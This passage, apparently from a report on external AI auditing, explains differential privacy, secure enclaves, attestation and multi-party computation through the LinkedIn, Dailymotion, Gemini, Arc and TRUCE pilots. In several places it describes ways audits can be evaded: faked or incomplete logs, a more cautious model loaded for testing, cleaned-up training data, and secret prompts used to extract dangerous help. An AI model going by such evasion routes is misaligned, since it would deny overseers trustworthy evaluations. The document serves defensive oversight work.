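A careful reviewer will notice a program that copies out the log, but may miss a leak spread over two queries. Suppose a researcher asks Dailymotion how many users in a small town watched a video about debt advice, and the answer is 212. The researcher then asks the same question but excludes people born on 3 May 1961, and the answer is 211. If only one user in the town was born on that day, the researcher now knows that this person watched the video.

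Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including one person in the data doesn't make any answer much more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much difference one person can make, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

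One person can change a count by at most 1, so the server makes the count private by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is 2.8 when ε = 0.5, and 95 per cent of answers then fall within 6 of the true count. The server might return 214.6 to the first question about the town and 209.3 to the second. The difference between these answers reveals very little about the person born on 3 May.

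The formula also limits what anyone can infer. If the researcher initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that this person had watched the video, one answer at ε = 0.5 can raise that to at most 62 per cent. But privacy losses add up over repeated queries, so the limit rises to 73 per cent after two answers and above 99 per cent after ten. A researcher who asked for the same count a hundred times and averaged the answers would reduce the typical error from 2.8 to 0.28, which is usually small enough to recover the true number by rounding.

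The owner therefore sets a privacy budget, the maximum total ε for all queries. When the budget is used up, the server rejects further queries. With a budget of 2, a researcher can run four queries at ε = 0.5 each, or twenty at ε = 0.1 each with a typical error of 14.

LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP's differential privacy library, and LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budgets. OpenDP describes the dataset as about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed in one session. Differential privacy limits an audit most when the question is about a small minority, because an error of 3 barely affects a count of 100,000 but can make a count of 8 useless.

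The amount of noise needed also depends on whether the server protects single rows or whole members. Noise of scale 1/ε hides one row, but a member who opened LinkedIn forty times could account for forty rows. To hide that member completely, the server would need to add forty times as much noise or limit the number of rows per person.

Differential privacy does not protect a company's business secrets. Dailymotion's main algorithm handles 77 per cent of its traffic, which a competitor might want to know. No single viewer affects the figure noticeably, so the noise that differential privacy adds would leave it almost unchanged. If an owner wants to keep such a number secret, someone has to read the query and refuse it.

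It is unclear how much Dailymotion used differential privacy, if at all. According to the British case study, the project's queries came with differential privacy guarantees. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, but they also describe one measurement made there as differentially private.

### What the researchers asked and found

At LinkedIn, the researchers asked whether viewing activity differed between industries and how the choice of recommendation algorithm affected which job advertisements people saw. The data covered 18 industry categories. Wagh and colleagues report that technology, finance and law were over-represented by a factor of two to three relative to their share of American employment, while service and government sectors were under-represented by similar amounts.

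The comparison does not establish the paper's claim that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. Lawyers and programmers may use LinkedIn more than cleaners do, in which case their industries would be over-represented under any algorithm. To find a bias in the ranking, a researcher would have to compare the posts that the algorithm put first with the other posts it could have put first, which a log of top-ranked posts does not contain.

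Dailymotion provided 10 million recommendation records from three algorithms, along with a "suggestiveness score" for each video that combined signals of violence and sexual content. The main algorithm recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two recommended only videos scoring below 0.5, perhaps because Dailymotion wanted to protect advertisers or comply with regulations. Beers and Toner summarise the result as showing that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

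The researchers also measured how unequally each algorithm spread its recommendations, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every item receives the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if a single item receives them all. Wagh and colleagues give these figures:

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
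| Dailymotion, algorithm A (main) | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* highlights the contrast between the two companies, but a LinkedIn feed draws heavily on each member's own contacts, so it would probably spread attention more widely than Dailymotion whatever the algorithm. The comparison within Dailymotion is more informative because both algorithms recommend videos on the same site. One of them concentrates attention far more than the other. The margins of error for LinkedIn's two algorithms overlap, so these figures do not show that the AI ranker treats posts less equally than its predecessor.

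The pilots don't answer the question that led to the initiative, whether recommendations draw people towards violent extremism. They measured what the algorithms showed, while Knott and colleagues wanted to know how recommendations change users' attitudes over time. Knott and colleagues also warned that tools of this kind are no substitute for talking to a company's engineers. For example, the cut-off at 0.5 in the log shows that two of Dailymotion's algorithms avoid suggestive videos, but not why. An engineer could probably have explained this quickly.

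The pilots show that people outside a company can run their own analyses on tens of millions of its records without seeing any of them. This was not easy, even with mock data. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller than the real data and its values clustered around an average, while the real values had long tails and many outliers. The researchers therefore had to send further requests to find out what the real data looked like before they could complete the analysis.

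Outliers cause particular trouble under differential privacy. To publish an average number of views, a program must first cap each value, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any one record can make. A cap of 100 that looked sensible on the mock data might truncate the view counts of the most popular posts in the real data. A cap of 10,000 would preserve those counts but require a hundred times as much noise. Each attempt to find a suitable cap by trial and error on the real data uses up some of the researcher's privacy budget.

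### Why not send an anonymised copy?

More simply, the owner could remove names and other sensitive details and send the researcher the rest, or send synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) of the University of Oxford tested how using such data affects an audit. They simulated audits of one model that predicts reoffending and another that predicts healthcare coverage. In each, the auditor tried to measure whether the model treated demographic groups differently.

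The study compared three levels of access. The auditor received only summary statistics at the first level, individual records with the model's decisions at the second, and individual records without the decisions at the third. Although the researchers deliberately chose one of the simplest auditing tasks, they found that removing or blurring details in individual records could greatly increase the error.

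The errors can favour the owner. In their summary of the work, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the Oxford researchers write that auditors with comprehensive data are very unlikely to overstate or understate a disparity, while those with incomplete data are more likely to underestimate it. When the data is poor, a finding of no worrying disparity therefore deserves less confidence than a finding of one, which the researchers conclude people should take seriously.

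Synthetic data also tended to hide disparities. A program that generates artificial records learns common patterns best and may lose unusual cases, which more often come from minorities. Some consultancies and non-profits nevertheless promote synthetic data for audits. The Oxford paper also warns that an organisation could hand over low-quality data, claim credit for openness and conceal the harm its model does.

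Summary statistics with differential privacy did much better, letting auditors assess fairness accurately on a range of measures with strong privacy for individuals. But a table of decisions by group doesn't help an auditor find out why a disparity exists or examine a group that the table leaves out. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want owners to publish such statistics as a minimum and also let auditors analyse the real, detailed records, either remotely or in a secure environment like those used under European law. They consider this combination the best option until AI audits have an institutional basis like that of financial audits.

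PySyft fits this recommendation fairly well. Its mock data may be synthetic and misleading, as the LinkedIn researchers found, but the final program runs on the real records, so bad mock data wastes time and privacy budget without distorting the final answer. The benefit depends on what the owner loads onto the server. Wagh and colleagues describe the data in both pilots as real but anonymised, and if an owner removes a column that auditors need, remote execution cannot recover it.

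### Trust in the owner's data

Unlike a laboratory test, a log of real recommendations records what the deployed system did, so an owner gains nothing by preparing a more cautious model for the auditors. This helps auditors establish that they are checking the right model and that it is the one in use, at least for the period the log covers.

But the advantage disappears if the log is false or incomplete, and the researchers had no way to tell whether it was. Beers and Toner note that the Dailymotion pilot used OpenMined's simplest set-up, in which, according to OpenMined, the auditor has to trust that the owner has not faked, swapped or altered the material. There is no sign that either company did so, but if Dailymotion had left out a category of violent videos, every program would still have run normally and returned a reassuring answer.

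There is also no proof that the computation ran correctly, since nothing shows that the number the owner releases came from the program it approved. Differential privacy makes small alterations harder to detect, because it adds random noise that makes even correctly computed answers to the same question differ.

The fairness of the test depends on both the researcher and the owner. The researcher writes the analysis, so the owner cannot choose an easy one, but the owner chooses the records and sometimes the measurements. The Dailymotion audit used the company's own suggestiveness score, so it would have missed any type of violent video that the score missed.

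An auditor could test whether a log is complete by using fake user accounts, an established way of studying platforms from outside. Suppose the auditor runs 200 accounts for a month, records the 5,000 recommendations they receive, and then submits a query that counts how many of the 5,000 appear in the log. Noise of about 3 in the count would not hide several hundred missing entries. The owner must publish a commitment to the log before seeing the query, or it could add the missing entries before answering. The auditor also needs evidence that the answer came from the committed log, which a zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave could provide. OpenMined plans stronger set-ups that include such checks, and Beers and Toner mention safeguards against deleted logs and swapped models as future additions.

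OpenMined concludes from the pilots that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. The pilots support this for questions that a summary of a log can answer. But in every deployment that Beers and Toner describe, the owner could reject any question, even when none of these barriers applied. Beers and Toner suggest legislation to make owners cooperate with important research that the owners would rather decline.

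## A Google model tested with neither side seeing the other's secrets

In the Dailymotion pilot, the company's staff read every query before it ran, and the researchers had no proof that the answers came from the programs they had written. A secure enclave can reduce both problems because it is meant to hide its contents from the machine's operator, and hardware attestation shows which program is running inside. A company loads its model into the enclave, an auditor loads the test questions, and the program they agreed on returns the result without showing either side the other's material.

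### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that used no real secrets. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used to run large AI models.

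PySyft, the software used in the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots, handled the approvals. A researcher wrote the test using mock files, and both organisations read the code and signed it. The enclave then received the real files over an encrypted channel, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest agreeing on the computation. Some found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

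The trial hid the model's weights, but the researcher could see its full architecture. This did no harm because the model was GPT-2, whose architecture is public. It would have been a serious gap for a commercial model, since architecture is one of the few things Anthropic later withheld even from METR's embedded team.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the reserve prompts

The first test with real secrets on both sides became public on 27 August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as partners. "Double-blind" means the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. Bucknall and colleagues call for this kind of mutual privacy.

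The test can be called the "first" only with its qualifiers, because MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, had already tested encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google enclave. "Frontier-class" is also a generous description of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been generally available since July 2025. It was small enough to run on a single H100.

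AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent audits of leading AI models, ran one of the two tests. Its founder, Miles Brundage, had led policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies. AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that tests whether a model gives dangerous or abusive answers. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran the other test with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

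In its own test, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then graded. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers. The partners published no safety score, so the public learned that the procedure could be carried out but nothing about how Gemini behaved. Brundage says AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses money from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

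The main technical account is *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). All thirty authors belong to the participating organisations, and half work for Google.

If the enclave worked as intended, AVERI can reuse the prompts on Google's next model, which would be risky after a test through an ordinary API. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. They expect the technical safeguard to matter most for tests of cyberattack skills and tests by government bodies.

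### Hardware attestation

Before AVERI sends its prompts to a machine in Google's data centre, it needs evidence that the machine is a genuine enclave running the agreed software. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The process then has four steps.

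1. **Measure the code.** As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The resulting measurements m change if anyone alters any layer.
2. **Sign the measurement.** The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one, sk, in its protected memory. The chip signs a report containing m, the public key pk and a random number n that the auditor has just supplied.
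3. **Check the signature.** The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that n is the number it sent, which rules out an old report. It then compares m with the value it expects for the agreed software.
4. **Release the key.** If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the prompts with a new key k, uses pk to lock k, and sends both to the enclave. Only the enclave has sk, so only the enclave can recover k and read the prompts. The model owner sends the weights in the same way.

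The last step follows the protocol in *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl and colleagues. The Google pilot was designed to send the material through encrypted connections, which serve the same purpose.

The comparison in step 3 helps only if the auditor knows which software produces the expected value of m. The usual solution is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the public source code and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Without one, the auditor knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but not what the program does.

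While the program runs, the chip uses a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key afterwards. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

### What the two sides have to approve

These protections were designed for one customer who distrusts a cloud provider. In a double-blind test, two users of the same machine distrust each other, and the chip alone cannot protect them because it would sign the measurement of any program, including one that sends all the prompts to Google. So both sides have to read the code before they load their secrets, and the enclave must run only code that both have approved.

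Reading all the code is difficult because some of it is secret too. The code that runs Gemini contains Google's trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list. Adding two tables of numbers, for example, reveals no trade secret and cannot send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, so an evaluator can approve code it cannot read, knowing that the code cannot send the prompts elsewhere.

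The two sides also have to agree on what leaves the enclave and who receives it, since a malicious test program could hide secrets in its results. If a test returns 1,000 answers of 500 characters each, the output is about half a megabyte. A small model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, so the answers could hold only about one part in 8,000 of the weights, even if every character carried stolen data. But half a megabyte is more than enough for a description of the architecture. A single score is too small to hold either, but the evaluator would learn much less from it about how the model fails.

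Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, so an owner who hosts the test could stop it halfway. Only a contract or a law can make the owner finish.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave's guarantees. The pilot did not meet that standard, for reasons given in the report. Some of Google's code remained closed because rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so the tool could not check that code against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds because each one requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

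Google was therefore the model owner, the cloud provider and the verifier. A dishonest Google could in principle have approved a machine that leaked the prompts, without help from Intel or NVIDIA, which made the chips. Nothing suggests that it did, but Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong for this pilot. The set-up protects better against accidents than against a dishonest Google. For example, it makes it less likely that a prompt is stored in a server log and later ends up in training data.

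Another cloud company could host the enclave, and AVERI could check the attestation itself. Google would then have no part in the verification, but AVERI would still have to trust the cloud company if any of that company's software were closed-source. Stanford researchers had this problem with a private chat system on H100 enclaves. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) says the design required trust only in NVIDIA, AMD and their firmware, but the demonstration also required trust in Microsoft because Azure's virtual machines ran closed-source code.

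Even a perfect version of the pilot would depend on the chip makers. If the secret numbers leak from a chip, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a forger can produce reports that pass every check. The lowest-level firmware is also closed. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud provider cannot alter it to target one of them.

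A processor's timing and its pattern of memory use can also reveal something about encrypted data (a side channel), and an attacker may be able to tamper with the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including one based on memory aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. The risk is greater when the machine is in the model owner's building, because the party with the most interest in the prompts also has physical access. Larger models add to the risk because they need many GPUs, and the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model, according to the paper on the 2024 trial.

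The agreed code may also contain mistakes. Attestation records what the enclave loaded at the start, so if the operating system allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. Enclave software therefore must not support remote login, screens or keyboards.

When researchers find a flaw, auditors can reject reports from the affected chips and repeat the test on repaired ones. This restores confidence in the score, but it cannot make leaked weights or prompts secret again. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so readers can choose whose attestation to believe. They acknowledge that every extra enclave receives a copy of the secrets and that one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

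### Speed and cost

Enclaves are attractive because they run large models at nearly normal speed. The report on the Google pilot puts the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's own 2023 description of the H100, and the report includes no measurement from the test. The report identifies legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, which is much the same finding as in the 2024 trial.

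Schnabl and colleagues measured an audit in an enclave. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and repeated the tests without an enclave. The accuracy figures below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A token is a word or part of a word.

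| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run and was 110 times slower, mostly because it had no GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times for the cost, but that figure matches the four-core run without an enclave. On the same four cores, the enclave reduced the speed by only about 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclave-capable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times. The overheads later measured on such GPUs are much lower.

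The uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the compressed one, so an audit of the compressed model understates what the full model knows. The enclave can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but someone still has to judge whether the compressed model's score is a fair substitute.

*Attestable Audits* links the audit to later use of the model. The enclave signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and posts it to a public log. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the log. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement that it came from the audited model. The report on the Google pilot describes no such check, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weights Google loaded were the ones it serves to customers.

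To provide this link, a company would have to serve all its customers from enclaves, which it may have other reasons to do. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running a commercial model this way to protect users' messages and the model's weights and architecture.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The Google pilot tested only the model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes several checks that also need a model's internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, argues for giving outside assessors this deeper access securely. Pour Demain later tried such access in enclaves run by the company Tinfoil, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights spread over eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The available figures come from Tinfoil, which has a commercial interest in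 the result.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on Tinfoil's blog, that the enclave added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time when a tool recorded the model's internal activity. In ordinary use it added 5 to 7 per cent, they report, although one set-up in their table shows 11 per cent.

They trace the difference to the connection between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at full speed in an enclave, but the chips have to encrypt everything that passes between them. Normally the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction, so little crosses the connection. The inspection tool cannot copy out internal activity during a replay, so it turns replay off, and the main processor sends each operation separately.

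The percentages compare inspection inside an enclave with inspection outside one, so they exclude the time inspection itself adds. In Tinfoil's table, an ordinary run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Inspection raised this to 1.567 seconds without an enclave and 2.168 seconds with one, nearly five times the ordinary run, so most of the extra time comes from the inspection tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the replay only for the layers an auditor wants to see. This would make inspection faster both inside and outside an enclave, but they have not yet built it.

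## Arc, an audit computed jointly on data nobody shares

AVERI's test of Gemini depended on the chip makers, because an enclave decrypts both sides' secrets inside one machine. Secure multi-party computation needs no such machine. The parties split their secrets into random-looking pieces, and several computers calculate on the pieces without combining them. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, which uses this technique to audit models trained on data that the participants will not show each other.

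### Computing on shares

The simplest way to split a secret is additive secret sharing. Suppose a bank wants to hide a customer's risk score of 7. It gives computer A a random number from 0 to 100, say 45, and gives 63 to computer B. The arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that totals start again from 0 when they reach 101, so 45 + 63 = 108 becomes 7. The number 45 reveals nothing about the score to A, because B's share could be any number from 0 to 100 and each would give a different score. For the same reason, 63 reveals nothing to B. The secret is safe as long as A and B do not pool their shares.

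The computers can add secrets without exchanging anything. All sums here are modulo 101. If a second bank splits a score of 9 into 80 and 30, A adds 45 and 80 to get 24, and B adds 63 and 30 to get 93. These results add up to 16, the sum of the two scores.

Multiplication is harder, because (45 + 63) × (80 + 30) contains terms such as 45 × 30, for which A would need B's share. The usual solution is to give the computers shares of two random numbers a and b, and of their product c, before the calculation starts. To multiply x by y, the computers reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random. Then

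xy = c + db + ea + de.

Since d and e are now public, each computer can independently work out its share of the right-hand side. If a = 20 and b = 50, then c = 91, and the computers reveal d = 88 and e = 60. Their final shares add up to 63, which is 7 × 9.

Every multiplication therefore needs messages between the parties, and one answer from a language model takes billions of multiplications. The computers can send many messages at once, but this doesn't reduce the total amount of data. Comparisons, such as checking whether a secret number is positive, need even more communication because neither share reveals the answer by itself. Neural networks use steps of this kind in every layer.

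The computational overhead also depends on how much the parties trust each other. Semi-honest security protects the secrets from parties who follow the procedure but study every message they receive. Malicious security also protects against parties who send false messages.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange of messages. An auditor encrypts a question, the owner's server runs the model on it in encrypted form, and the auditor decrypts the answer. In one well-known scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate a neural network.

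Computing on encrypted data takes a lot of computing power. An encrypted number takes up far more space than the original, and each operation adds noise that the server has to clear before it corrupts the answer. Lycklama and colleagues write that joint computation on shares typically performs better. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference, spreads the work on a single block of Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, over four of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. In the enclave tests for *Attestable Audits*, a compressed model with the same number of weights ran on four ordinary processor cores.

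Encryption alone also gives the auditor no evidence that the owner used the right model, because an encrypted answer from a different model looks the same.

### A trusted auditor with the wrong file

Secret data makes it easier to deceive an auditor. Suppose three banks jointly train a model that rates borrowers, and a customer refused a loan wants to know which training records led to the refusal. A bank with biased records could submit a cleaned-up file to the audit, and nobody would notice because no one else has seen the original.

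Even an auditor all the banks trust cannot solve this problem. Lycklama and colleagues point out that an auditor who receives the data after training cannot tell whether it is the data the model was trained on. To be sure, the auditor would have had to watch all of training and every later use of the model.

The banks could instead keep one joint computation running from training to audit, but they would have to store and refresh secret shares for years. Every customer who might ask for an audit would also have to take part, and extra parties slow the computation. In tests for *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 1.81 seconds with four, even without network delay.

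Arc keeps training, use and audit separate and ties them together with commitments:

1. **Training.** Each bank commits to its dataset, and the computers check that the shares they received match the commitment. After training they commit to the model and to the random choices made along the way. The computers and the banks sign the list of commitments.
2. **Use.** When a customer receives a decision, the computers commit to the customer's details and the decision, and the model's owner signs. The customer keeps a receipt of 720 bytes, however large the model is.
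3. **Audit.** The customer presents the receipt and chooses an audit from an agreed list. The banks and the model's owner enter their data and model again as shares. If an input does not match its commitment, the computation stops and the computers learn whose input it was. Otherwise they run the audit and send the result to the customer.

A bank also cannot quietly block an audit by dropping out, because the protocol identifies whoever caused the failure. A company that trains or runs the model on its own machines, rather than jointly, can supply a zero-knowledge proof of the work instead of the computers' signatures.

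### Checking the data against the commitment

The obvious way to check a bank's shares is to compute the hash of the data jointly and compare it with the published one. But a hash function consists largely of operations that are expensive on shares. Arc replaces the hash with a polynomial. It treats the numbers in a dataset, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>d</sub>, as coefficients:

g(z) = x<sub>1</sub>z + x<sub>2</sub>z<sup>2</sup> + … + x<sub>d</sub>z<sup>d</sup>.

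The bank commits to a polynomial g using a scheme that later lets it prove the value of g at a single point. At the check, the bank also commits to a random mask ω. The computers then draw a random number β and calculate ρ = ω + g(β) from the shares. This step only adds shares and multiplies them by public numbers, so each computer does its part alone before they combine the results. The mask stops ρ from revealing anything about the data. The bank must then prove that the polynomial it committed to, evaluated at β, plus the committed mask equals ρ.

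For a dataset of two numbers, 3 and 5, with β = 10 and ω = 40, ρ is 40 + 30 + 500 = 570, which is 65 modulo 101. If the bank enters 3 and 6 at the audit, the computers get 64, and the bank cannot prove that value from its old commitment. Two different datasets of d numbers give the same result for at most d values of β. Arc uses a range for β so large that the chance of such a match is negligible even for datasets of millions of numbers.

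Lycklama and colleagues compared this polynomial check with joint hashing on an image model. Over a full training run, hashing added 9.8 hours and the polynomial check added 4.2 minutes.

### The audits and their cost

Lycklama and colleagues measured four kinds of audit, each of which examines a single decision.

- The robustness audit adds random noise to the customer's details many times and tests whether the decision stays the same. The customer receives a yes or a no.
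- The fairness audit does the same with noise shaped by a regulator's definition of which applicants count as similar.
- An audit called KNN-Shapley scores each training record by its contribution to the decision. It finds the records that the model represents internally in much the same way as the customer's details, and checks whether their labels agree with the decision.
- Kernel SHAP estimates which of the customer's own details mattered most, by swapping some of them for values from the training data.

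The fairness audit can show that the model would have treated a similar applicant the same way. A regulator can't use it to determine whether the model scores men and women alike overall, because that would require a test over many people.

The tests used four models and three computers on a local network. In this table, the time Arc added is in brackets:

| Model and task | Weights | Joint training, semi-honest | Joint training, malicious |
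|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, predicting income | 3,000 | 2 min (+4.8 s) | 14.7 min (+14.4 s) |
| LeNet, reading handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 h (+1.3 min) | 14.6 h (+3.9 min) |
| AlexNet variant, classifying small images | 3.9 million | 15.2 h (+4.2 min) | 5.3 days (+13.3 min) |
| BERT, a language model, on questions about texts | 85 million | 5.4 days (+11.1 min) | 4.2 weeks (+28.9 min) |

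Many of these times are extrapolations from a small number of training steps. They show that joint training takes most of the time and Arc adds little. Even a short round of further training for BERT, on 2,500 examples, would take 5.4 days with semi-honest security. The delays of a long-distance connection make training much slower, and Lycklama and colleagues estimate 48.6 weeks for the AlexNet variant with malicious security. They did not attempt BERT under those conditions, which they consider beyond the state of the art.

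Audits take less time. For the income model, the robustness and fairness audits took a few seconds at most on the local network. KNN-Shapley has to run the whole training set through the model, and on the AlexNet variant it took about 12 minutes with semi-honest security and 50 minutes with malicious security. Over a simulated long-distance connection, these times rose to roughly 9.5 and 54 hours.

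A bank that entered false records from the start would still pass every check. Audit results can also leak information. KNN-Shapley, for example, reveals to the customer how much individual training records contributed, and Lycklama and colleagues warn that whoever draws up the list of permitted audits has to weigh this loss of privacy.

### A secret model and secret questions

The same technique can test a finished model without showing its weights to the auditor or the test questions to the model's owner. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) calls this private benchmarking. It cites a survey estimating that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test questions from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models by running the tests on them. In *TRUCE*, the model owner supplies the weights as shares, the auditor supplies the questions and correct answers, and the two sides' machines calculate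 the score together.

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India tested Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,153 passages. Each passage took 0.053 seconds on a machine run by a trusted third party. Using an enclave on an H100 added about 1 per cent to that time. Joint computation took 12.3 seconds per passage, about 230 times as long as on the third party's machine. At these speeds, the whole test takes under five minutes on the third party's machine and 17.6 hours jointly.

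The joint test also requires 199 terabytes of traffic, or about 39 gigabytes per passage. The two machines were connected at 24 gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, the transfer would take 18 days.

Longer answers would take far longer to compute. In the test, the model predicts one missing word, whereas AVERI's prompts required full answers, which a language model produces one token at a time. At 12.3 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take about an hour. Software can save some of that time by reusing earlier work.

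Joint computation protects the weights and the questions, but all parties have to know the model's architecture. The measurements also assume semi-honest parties. Malicious security would stop an owner from sending false messages during the test, but not from loading a more cautious model at the start. Preventing that requires a commitment to the model and a check like Arc's.

When the questions are secret, the owner may reasonably ask whether they are any good. Rajore and colleagues propose that the auditor commit to every question separately, then reveal 100 of them, picked at random by an independent checker, to the checker but not the owner. If fewer than 95 per cent of the questions were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is below 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. The auditor also has to prove in zero knowledge that the test used the committed questions, so that it cannot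 switch to a worse set after the check.

### Newer measurements

The *TRUCE* test ran on software called Sigma. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) replaced Sigma's method for steps other than addition and multiplication, and made Sigma 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast. If the gain carried over to Llama 2, each passage would still take at least 8 seconds.

These are their figures for processing one text of 128 tokens, with one GPU for each of the two parties:

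| Model | Time | Traffic | Random material prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.07 s | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo, a larger open model | 5.12 s | 3.92 GB | 65.7 GB |

The last column contains the random numbers for multiplication and similar material for comparisons. The parties can use it only once, so a thousand questions to GPT-Neo would need about 66 terabytes of it. Ma and colleagues assume that a dealer prepares this material. The dealer sees no weights or questions, but a dealer who secretly helped one side could expose the other side's secrets.

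The times do not include realistic network delays. For BERT-base, a small language model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds and projected 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 seconds over a longer distance. They assume semi-honest parties and, unless stated otherwise, a model whose weights are public. Their main aim is to hide customers' questions, so an audit of a secret model could take longer.

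Hiding the questions also prevents the owner from noticing misuse. An auditor with a private channel to a powerful model could ask it for dangerous help while claiming to test it. Ma and colleagues suggest controlling who may connect, limiting the number of queries, and checking answers at points where the system reveals them.

### Five petabytes for an eight-layer network

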